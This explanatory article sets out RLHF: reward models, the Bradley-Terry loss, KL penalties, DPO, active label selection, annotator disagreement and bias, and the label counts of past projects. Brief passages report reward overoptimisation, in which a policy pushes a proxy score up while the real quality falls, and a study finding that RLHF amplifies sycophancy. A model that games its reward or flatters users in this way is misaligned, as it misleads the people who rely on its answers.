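# Selective human feedback and full RLHF: how many human labels reward models need, and how well the resulting models follow intent

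## How human preferences become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to text summarisation. By 2022 they were using it to turn general-purpose text predictors into assistants.

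Lambert estimates in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that getting the most out of human judgements costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use fewer of them, for instance by picking the comparisons most worth labelling, or by letting an AI model label the rest and auditing the trained model's behaviour afterwards. The baseline for these methods is full RLHF, in which people label every comparison in the training set. Whether a model trained with fewer human labels follows its users' intent equally well depends on what each label contributes to training, which in turn depends on how the standard method works.

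### From demonstrations to comparisons

A pretrained language model predicts the next word of a web page, which is a different task from following an instruction. Supervised fine-tuning brings the model closer to following instructions by training it to imitate good answers that people have written to a sample of prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors were hired to write these answers and do the later labelling for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

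Demonstrations are slow to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. So the next step is to sample two or more answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and ask a person to compare them. Each judgement that one answer is better than another is a preference label.

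In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with an AI assistant in a chat window. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the team discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight.

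Ouyang and colleagues instead asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. These comparisons are strongly correlated because they all come from one person's reading of one prompt. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from a prompt together instead. This matters for counting labels, because 36 comparisons from one ranking probably carry less information than 36 comparisons on different prompts.

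Lambert notes that a label marks the chosen answer only as better than the alternatives shown, and that all of the answers, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

To turn labels into scores, most projects rely on a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

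$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two answers to it, and ≻ means that a labeller prefers the answer on the left. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is the hidden score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts any number into a probability.

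If the two rewards are 2.0 and 1.0, their difference is 1.0. Since σ(1.0) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3.0 gives about 95%.

Because only the gaps between scores matter, no number of labels can determine the scores' absolute level. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. An answer that scores 2.0 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1.0 on another. Teams set the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

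Nobody observes the hidden reward directly. The reward model estimates it, and is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters θ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where *n* is the number of preference labels, *y_w* is the answer the labeller preferred, *y_l* is the one the labeller passed over, *r_θ* is the reward model's score, and log is the natural logarithm. In the example above, a labeller who picks the first answer adds 0.31 to the sum, and one who picks the second adds 1.31. The surprising label also pushes the scores harder, by a factor of 0.73 against 0.27. If a hundred people judged this pair and 73 of them chose the first answer, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1.0,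 where the predicted probability equals the real split.

Bai and colleagues checked whether fitted scores behave this way. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the share of correct predictions at each score gap followed the logistic curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The fit worsened at high scores, which the next stage of training pushes towards.

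### Training the policy

In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a model that acts. It writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The usual choice has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the model. People label nothing at this stage. The score is now a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, and the policy trains to maximise

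$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average, ρ is the distribution of prompts, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The reference policy π_ref is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training started. *D*_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. For example, an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy does loses β × 2.3 from its reward, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

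Ziegler and colleagues, who adopted the penalty from earlier work, gave several reasons for using it. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, and it preserves variety. In their style-writing tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The penalty also helps limit overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

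The strength of the KL penalty varies between projects. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 reward points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.1 points changes a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference policy with the probability of each answer multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled. Solving that equation for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, so the prompt term cancels, and the reward-model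 loss turns into a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, with the largest updates where the policy's implied ranking is most wrong. DPO reduces computation and engineering work but does not by itself reduce the number of labels needed, because it trains on the same preference data, usually a fixed set. Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can be the better choice when data efficiency is the main concern.

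### Where human effort can be saved

Apart from the demonstrations, all the human effort goes into comparing answers. A developer can reduce this effort by using fewer prompts, pairs of answers, or people.

Some prompts are hardly worth labelling. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, and asked labellers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. A model can generate any number of answers to each remaining prompt, but many pairs of answers would be uninformative because the two are nearly identical or the reward model already predicts with confidence which one labellers will prefer. Active selection uses a model's current state to choose which comparisons go to the labellers. A fair test measures it against a random baseline, which is the same number of comparisons chosen at random.

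Annotators also differ in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the reward gap by a reliability factor for each annotator. In the earlier example, a factor of 2 raises the probability from 73% to 88%, and a factor of 0 lowers it to 50%. A selection method can then choose both the comparison and the annotator who labels it.

A developer can also replace human labels with AI labels, which are preference labels from a language model. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF now skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Lambert adds that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public.

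These ways of reducing human labeling carry different risks. Selecting which prompts and pairs people label assumes that fewer labels can carry nearly the same information. With AI labels, the reward model learns to predict another model's choices, and if those choices differ systematically from people's, collecting more AI labels will not correct the difference.

Experiments on selection also often use a model in place of the human labeller. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier that rates how positive a text is, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 queries trained the policy nearly as well as direct access to the classifier's scores. Simulated annotators make experiments less expensive, but this one always chose the higher-scoring text, and no group of people is that consistent.

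### Offline and online collection

The timing of labelling also matters. In offline collection, people finish labelling answers from the starting model before policy training begins. In online collection, the developer keeps sampling answers from the policy as it changes, sends them to labellers, and retrains the reward model. The argument for online collection is that, after enough training, the policy produces answers unlike any in the reward model's labelled data.

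Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline collection of human labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with online collection 71% of the time. On the simpler style tasks, the researchers found practically no difference between the two methods.

Most large projects cannot update a model after every label, so developers update the policy, collect a large batch of labels on its answers, and repeat. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls this "iterative RLHF". Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle roughly every week for about five weeks.

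They also ran a controlled test of two policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's comparisons used only answers from the initial model. The second's were drawn evenly from the initial model, a version that kept only its best-scoring samples, and the later RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This was a single pair of training runs, but the label count and settings were identical, so the gain came from which answers people had compared.

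Online collection requires labellers to be available throughout training, and Ziegler and colleagues considered the offline process much simpler. Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the range of a policy's answers, which makes later batches less varied. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by giving crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

### Uncertainty that labels remove and disagreement that they do not

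A reward model can predict a 50% preference either because it has seen too few relevant labels (epistemic uncertainty) or because people are evenly divided (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty. They can also help us measure aleatoric uncertainty more precisely, but they cannot remove it.

Researchers usually separate the two with an ensemble of reward models, each trained from a different random starting point or on a different sample of the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing such methods, gives the standard decomposition. The total variance of a label equals the variance of the ensemble members' predictions (epistemic) plus the average of the label variances the members predict (aleatoric).

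Ten reward models in an ensemble might all predict a 50% chance that a person prefers the first of two answers. For another pair of answers, five might predict 90% and five 10%. The average prediction is 50% and the total variance is 0.25 in both cases. All of the variance is aleatoric for the first pair, but 0.16 of it is epistemic for the second, with the remaining 0.09 aleatoric, so labels on the second pair would show which half of the ensemble is right. A selection rule based only on how close the average prediction is to 50% would rank the two pairs equally, and may use up labels on questions that have no settled answer.

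Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets of real user requests. After excluding ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Mistakes explain a minority of these disagreements. Annotators also differed over how long or technical an answer should be, or what an underspecified prompt meant. For example, when given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a database and the other printed only a command prompt.

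The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this kind of split because it assumes one reward shared by everyone, with random noise around it. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way scored one answer above the other by about as much on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual label. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, a model trained on majority votes still gave its favoured answer a 66% chance on average. A policy trained on such scores learns one group's taste as if everybody shared it. The team also trained a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores instead of a single number, and it was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

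### Preference accuracy, win rate and intent fidelity

Experiments commonly measure a reward model by its preference accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons (those not used in training) where it gives the higher score to the answer preferred in the reference labels. Guessing gets 50%, and human disagreement keeps the practical ceiling well below 100%. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% on labellers whose judgements were used in training and 69.6% on other labellers. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a person's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

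The figure also depends on how hard the comparisons are. One reward model from Bai and colleagues scored 74% when comparing answers from the initial model, 70% on pre-filtered answers, and 67% on answers from later policies, where both candidates tended to be good.

A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which a human or model judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference model's. It means little unless the reference model and the judge are named. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. *RewardUQ* and some other work use "win rate" to mean preference accuracy, so the two terms are easy to confuse.

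High preference accuracy does not guarantee a high win rate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to optimization, which moves the policy toward the answers that the reward model scores highest, including some it overrates. The overrated answers may be rare or absent in the held-out comparisons.

Neither number directly measures intent fidelity, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what the person giving the instruction wanted, including limits they left unstated. For example, a tenant might draft a long email to her landlord about a broken boiler and ask a model to make it shorter and more polite. The model's version is both, but it omits her note that she is away on Friday, the day the landlord had offered to send someone, so the plumber will come when nobody is home.

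A labeller comparing two shortened versions might well choose the smoother one and not notice the missing detail. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the underlying problem, which is that their labellers had not written the prompts and so could misunderstand what the user meant.

Unstated limits matter more once a model can act. The tenant would not think to ask the model to hold the email until she has read it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its published rules for model behaviour, tells models to follow the letter and spirit of instructions. When an instruction leaves details open, the model should fill them in while carefully controlling side effects.

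Other researchers define related terms more narrowly. *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between whether an output includes something for each element the user asked for and whether that content matches what the user specified. It uses "intent fidelity" only for the match. Of its English-language outputs, 58.6% had a perfect overall score but a measurable shortfall in intent.

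*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) instead tests whether a model's answers stay equally good when users word the same intent differently. A model could pass this consistency test even if it dropped the Friday warning under every wording.

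## What theory says about how many labels are needed

A preference label is useful if it helps narrow down which reward model is right. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which links the number of observations to the precision of an estimate. Most theory on choosing comparisons starts from Fisher information and assumes the Bradley-Terry model is true.

### The information in one comparison

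Take a pair of answers with reward gap Δ, so that a labeller prefers the first with probability *p* = σ(Δ). Write *c* = 1 if the labeller picks the first answer and *c* = 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label changes with Δ at the rate *c* − *p*. At the true gap this slope averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information:

$$\mathcal{I}(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(c-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

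A pair at *p* = 0.5 scores 0.25, and a pair at *p* = 0.95 scores 0.0475, about a fifth as much. With *n* independent labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(*n p*(1 − *p*)). Reducing it to 0.2 takes 100 labels at *p* = 0.5 and about 526 at *p* = 0.95. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the lopsided case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result shows little about either player's ability.

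A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has labelled, and it does so through features. In the simplest version the reward is *r*(*x*, *y*) = θᵀφ(*x*, *y*), where φ is a list of *d* numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer, and θ holds one weight for each. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting this reward model is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, *z* = φ(*x*, *y*₁) − φ(*x*, *y*₂). The number of features is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. The information about all the weights together is a matrix:

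$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^{\top}$$

Its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights once there are enough labels.

### Why close pairs are not enough

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest for pairs whose *p* is closest to 50%, which is a reason to label those pairs. But each label gives information only about the direction in which its two answers' features differ. The closest pairs may all differ in the same direction, so labelling only them could leave other directions unmeasured.

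Suppose answers have two features, politeness and completeness, and labellers are indifferent to politeness (weight 0) but care strongly about completeness (weight 2.94). Pairs that differ by one unit of politeness then split 50-50, and pairs that differ by one unit of completeness split 95-5. A rule that selects the pairs closest to 50-50 would use all its labels on politeness, which has no effect on labellers' preferences.

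| Labels on politeness / completeness | Standard error, politeness | Standard error, completeness | Determinant of the information matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.20 | unbounded | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.21 | 1.45 | 10.7 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 29.7 |

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, produced the same failure in a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features. Sixty pairs had large reward gaps and pointed in varied directions. The other forty had small gaps and pointed in the same direction except in the component that set the gap. A rule that always chose the pair nearest to 50% concentrated on these forty. After 20,000 labels, the preferred answer passed a confidence test for far fewer pairs under this rule than under any other they tried, including random choice. They built the pool to expose this weakness, so the result shows that the failure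 can happen but doesn't measure how often.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), building on a result by Pukdee and colleagues, relates the number of labels needed to the margin between answers and the connectivity of the comparisons, which is another kind of coverage. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, and the groups share no features, labels within each group leave the groups' relative order unknown.

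### D-optimal selection on the last layer

D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, balances closeness against coverage by choosing the set of comparisons whose information matrix has the largest determinant. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and a larger determinant makes the ellipsoid's volume smaller. If the comparisons provide no information about one direction, the determinant is zero, as in the first row of the table. In that example, the determinant is largest when the labels are split evenly, even though each completeness label provides a fifth as much information.

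Shen and colleagues adapted this idea to neural reward models. They used the current reward model's prediction in place of the true *p*, which is unknown. Because a neural network is not linear in its inputs, they used the outputs of its last hidden layer as the features, and they retrained the whole network after each batch of labels. Searching every possible batch is infeasible, so they ranked candidates by how fast the determinant would change with each one's weight and chose the highest-ranked ones. A second version also counted the information in earlier labels, which discourages choosing candidates in directions that past batches have already covered.

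They tested eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with answers from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The reward model was a small network on top of fixed text embeddings. It learned more from a given number of labels when either of the two D-optimal rules selected them, and the results varied less between runs. The D-optimal rules also did better with small batches and frequent retraining.

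An existing "golden" reward model, rather than people, supplied all the labels in these experiments. It also served as the ground truth when the team checked how well the new model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt. The results therefore show how efficiently each rule recovers another model's scores when all the labels come from a single consistent source.

The team also tried comparisons across prompts, in which the annotator judges whether one answer suits its prompt better than another answer suits a different prompt. In most cases this raised efficiency for every rule, with the largest gain for the rule that picks pairs nearest to 50%. A likely reason is that pairs from different prompts differ in more directions, which adds variety that this rule does not select for.

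Cross-prompt labels could also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, which ordinary labels cannot do. But the golden model had a score for every prompt and answer, so it could always make a cross-prompt comparison, while a person may have no stable opinion on whether a condolence letter is better than a database query. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a single scale of value across prompts, and that the scale may change too abruptly between prompts for one prompt to inform another.

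### What selection guarantees when prompts are fixed

Experiments with one pool of data cannot show how a method would do on another, so theorists look for guarantees. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail badly when the budget of *T* labels is far smaller than the number of prompts *N*. They measure failure by the suboptimality gap, the reward that the trained policy π_T loses on its worst prompt:

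$$R(T) = \max_{x}\Big[\max_{a} r^*(x,a) - r^*\big(x,\pi_T(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *r*\* is the true reward and *a* ranges over the available answers.

The proof uses two features and two answers per prompt. The first answer's features minus the second's are (1, 0) on every prompt but one, where they are (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the first answer is better by α/2 on every prompt. Random sampling will probably miss the exceptional prompt. If it does, and every label favours the first answer, the best-fitting weights of length α are (α, 0). These weights make the first answer look worse by α/2 on the exceptional prompt, so the policy picks the wrong answer there.

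When α = 2 log(*N* − 1), labelling errors are very rare and the failure has probability at least 1 − 2*T*/*N*. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the policy has at least a 98% chance of losing 9.2 reward points on the odd prompt.

Two labels, one on an ordinary prompt and one on the odd prompt, both favouring the first answer, would have been enough to recover the true weights exactly. The odd prompt can be identified from its features before anyone labels it, so the advantage here comes more from covering unusual prompts than from choosing prompts in response to earlier labels. The example also depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001 points, which a developer could ignore if they cared about typical quality rather than rare dangerous requests.

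For their own method, which labels the prompt and pair with the most uncertain reward gap, Das and colleagues prove an upper bound. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights, it is

$$R(T) \lesssim d\,\sqrt{\kappa/T}$$

where κ is the largest value that 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) can take. Four times as many labels halve the bound. If some pair splits 95-5, κ is at least 21, and it can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. In the constructed example κ is at least about *N*, so the bound becomes useful only once the budget exceeds the number of prompts. The theorem thus does not prove that active selection succeeds there on a small budget, although the two-label calculation suggests that it would.

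A bound of this type is the same for easy and hard problems with equal *d* and κ. Zhao and Jun instead derive one that depends on the problem at hand. They ask how many labels it takes to identify the better answer in every candidate pair, with probability at least 1 − δ. The main term is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z^{\top}\theta^*)^2}$$

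where λ gives the share of labels spent on each pair, *H*(λ) is the average information per label under that division, and θ\* holds the true weights. The numerator, divided by the number of labels, is the variance of a pair's estimated reward gap. The denominator is the square of its true gap. The ratio is therefore roughly how many labels it takes for the estimate to stand clear of zero, and ρ\* is that number for the hardest pair under the best division of labels. With a single feature, a gap of 1 gives a ratio of about 5, and a gap of 0.1 gives about 400.

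No method can do much better on this task. If no pair is more lopsided than 95-5, Zhao and Jun's lower bound implies that any method meeting the same standard on every problem needs at least 0.38 ρ\* log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average. The leading term of their upper bound matches this up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The remaining terms are less encouraging, because the theoretical algorithm begins with a warm-up phase whose length grows with the square of the number of features. For 4,096 features, the formula gives more than 20 billion labels for the warm-up alone. The practical version used only five labels per feature, but the paper does not prove the guarantee for that version. Bounds like these show how the need for labels grows with the difficulty of a problem, but they are little help in setting a budget.

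Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule. It subtracts the size of each pair's estimated reward gap from the uncertainty of that estimate, then labels the pair with the largest result. Once a pair's better answer is clear, it gets no more labels, even if the size of the gap is still uncertain. In an example with *d* unrelated directions, one of which has a small gap ε, the greedy rule needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε² labels. A rule based only on uncertainty needs *d*/ε², because it spreads labels almost evenly and gives every direction as many as the hardest one needs. For *d* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the greedy rule needs 200 labels and the uncertainty rule needs 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

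These guarantees assume one true reward, linear in known features, and no exact ties. The annotator disagreements that Zhang and colleagues documented cast doubt on the last assumption. If people split 50.25% to 49.75% between two answers, the gap is 0.01, and the pair would need about 40,000 labels by the single-feature calculation, although choosing the wrong answer would make almost no difference. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy trained on it.

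### Exploration while the policy changes

In online collection, the choice of comparisons also determines which answers the policy learns to give. Theorists measure performance by regret, the total shortfall of the policies used along the way:

$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big]$$

*J* is the KL-penalised objective from policy training, evaluated with the true reward, and π\* is the policy that maximises it. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average policy approaches the best one.

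Several earlier algorithms explore by optimism, which means giving extra credit to answers whose reward is uncertain. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how this can fail when the feedback comes from comparisons. Suppose one answer has true reward 1 and two others have reward 0. If the first comparison is between the two bad answers, both remain uncertain relative to the good one. The algorithm then gives them extra credit and compares them with each other again, which never resolves that uncertainty.

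Li and Yan prove that one such algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the best objective value for exp(*r*_max/β)/2 rounds. Here *r*_max is the largest reward the model allows, and β is the KL coefficient. At *r*_max = 1 and β = 0.02, close to the value they report for InstructGPT, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. Drawing one of the two answers from a fixed reference policy does not reliably fix this, because if the reference answers are poor, the other answer nearly always wins and *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero.

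Their own algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy. It also measures uncertainty relative to the previous policy, so the comparisons reduce the uncertainty that drives exploration. Its regret grows as *T*^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by factors that are polynomial in the number of answers and *r*_max. The regret of earlier methods grows as √*T*, but with a factor exponential in *r*_max/β. The new exponent is 0.505 for β = 0.02, only slightly above the earlier 0.5, and 0.667 for β = 1.

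The analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of answers, and it assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Polynomial dependence on the number of answers is an improvement for a short list, but the number of possible paragraphs is enormous. Extending the result to many prompts remains an open problem. The example of the two bad answers is still a warning for language models, because it requires only a policy that keeps generating the same few kinds of answer.

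### Biased and partly informed annotators

All these guarantees treat a label as an unbiased, noisy reading of one underlying reward. Under that assumption, more labels always help. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, drop it. In each of *K* rounds, *M* sources judge the same comparison. The sources could be people or AI models, and each may deviate systematically from an ideal judge. The deviations in a source's preference probabilities add up to at most ω over all rounds. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret of their algorithm is at most

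$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

and no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms. Extra sources shrink the first term by averaging out noise, but leave the second alone.

Suppose every source is off by one percentage point in every round. Then ω = 0.01*K*, which overtakes √*K* at about 10,000 rounds with one source and at about 2,500 rounds with four. From then on, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, however many labels the developer buys. Regret can be even higher if a method treats biased labels as unbiased. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which pooling the labels this way gives regret of order ω√*K*, up to a maximum of *K*.

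The framework counts every departure from the ideal judge as error, so it does not fit the many cases where annotators disagree because they want different things and no single ideal judge exists.

Two papers find the same limit without using rounds or regret. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the reward that training would reach with unlimited data, and finds that if raters favour agreement with their own views, the reward does too. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that an observer with only passive records of behaviour cannot tell a biased user from an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. The observer would have to intervene by changing what the user encounters.

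Annotators can also be sincere and simply miss things. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a label as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the reward gap a careful reader would perceive, *a* is the attention the annotator gives to the difference, and *b* is a default leaning, for instance towards the more fluent answer. The Fisher information about Δ becomes *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), even when *a* and *b* are known.

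For the tenant's email, careful readers might have a 95% chance of choosing the version that keeps the note about Friday, which corresponds to a gap of 3. Hurried annotators with *a* = 0.05 and no default leaning would have only a 54% chance of choosing it. A Bradley-Terry model would score the pair as nearly tied, so a rule that selects close pairs would tend to pick it. The model would give the pair an information score close to the maximum of 0.25, although the actual information is about 0.0006. Xing's lower bound implies that deciding which version is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, would take at least 145 such labels.

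If the annotators also lean towards the smoother version by *b* = −0.5, only 41% choose the one with the note. More labels would then make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. A developer also cannot solve for *a*, *b* and Δ separately, because the labels determine only the sum *b* + *a*Δ. Xing proves a version of the bound that covers adaptively chosen questions, so active selection cannot make up for inattention unless it changes how much attention annotators pay.

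Uneven attention can make a reward model rank answers wrongly even when most labels on every pair are correct. In one of Xing's examples, answer A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to notice. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A. Unlimited labels in the same proportions would not change this, but labelling A against B much more often than the other pairs would rank A first. So when the preference model is wrong, the selection rule affects which ranking the reward model converges to as well as how fast it converges.

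Xing tested real votes for signs of this problem, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would sum to zero apart from noise. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the signal's squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with a single score, and noise alone would produce a value that large less than 1% of the time. The departure from a single score was small, about 0.003 bits per vote, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many prompts and users, so differences in taste could produce loops even if every voter paid attention.

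Response times can distinguish cases that additional votes cannot. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response time was informative. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between people. Judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, but annotation platforms could easily record response times.

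*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that a binary label can be too coarse to identify hidden differences between annotators, so it considers repeat judgements and an option to abstain. In its analysis, the number of such responses needed per comparison grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under Xing's model, repetition alone would still not distinguish a small reward gap from a large one that annotators overlook. To tell them apart, a developer would have to change how people evaluate the answers, for example by giving them more time or pointing out that one version has dropped the Friday note.

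## How much human labelling the standard method has used

Earlier projects are a better guide to how much labelling to plan for than theoretical bounds are. Five projects span the period when RLHF moved from video games to chat assistants.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant followed in 2022, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its chat models.

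| Project | Human labels | Who labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Mostly contractors; an author on two robot tasks | Reward model assumes 10% of answers are random |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 pairs of summaries | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 72% between labellers, 73% with researchers |
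| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers on 33,207 prompts | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale | 72.6% between labellers |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | About 162,000 pairs of chat replies | Crowdworkers, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk | About 63% with researchers |
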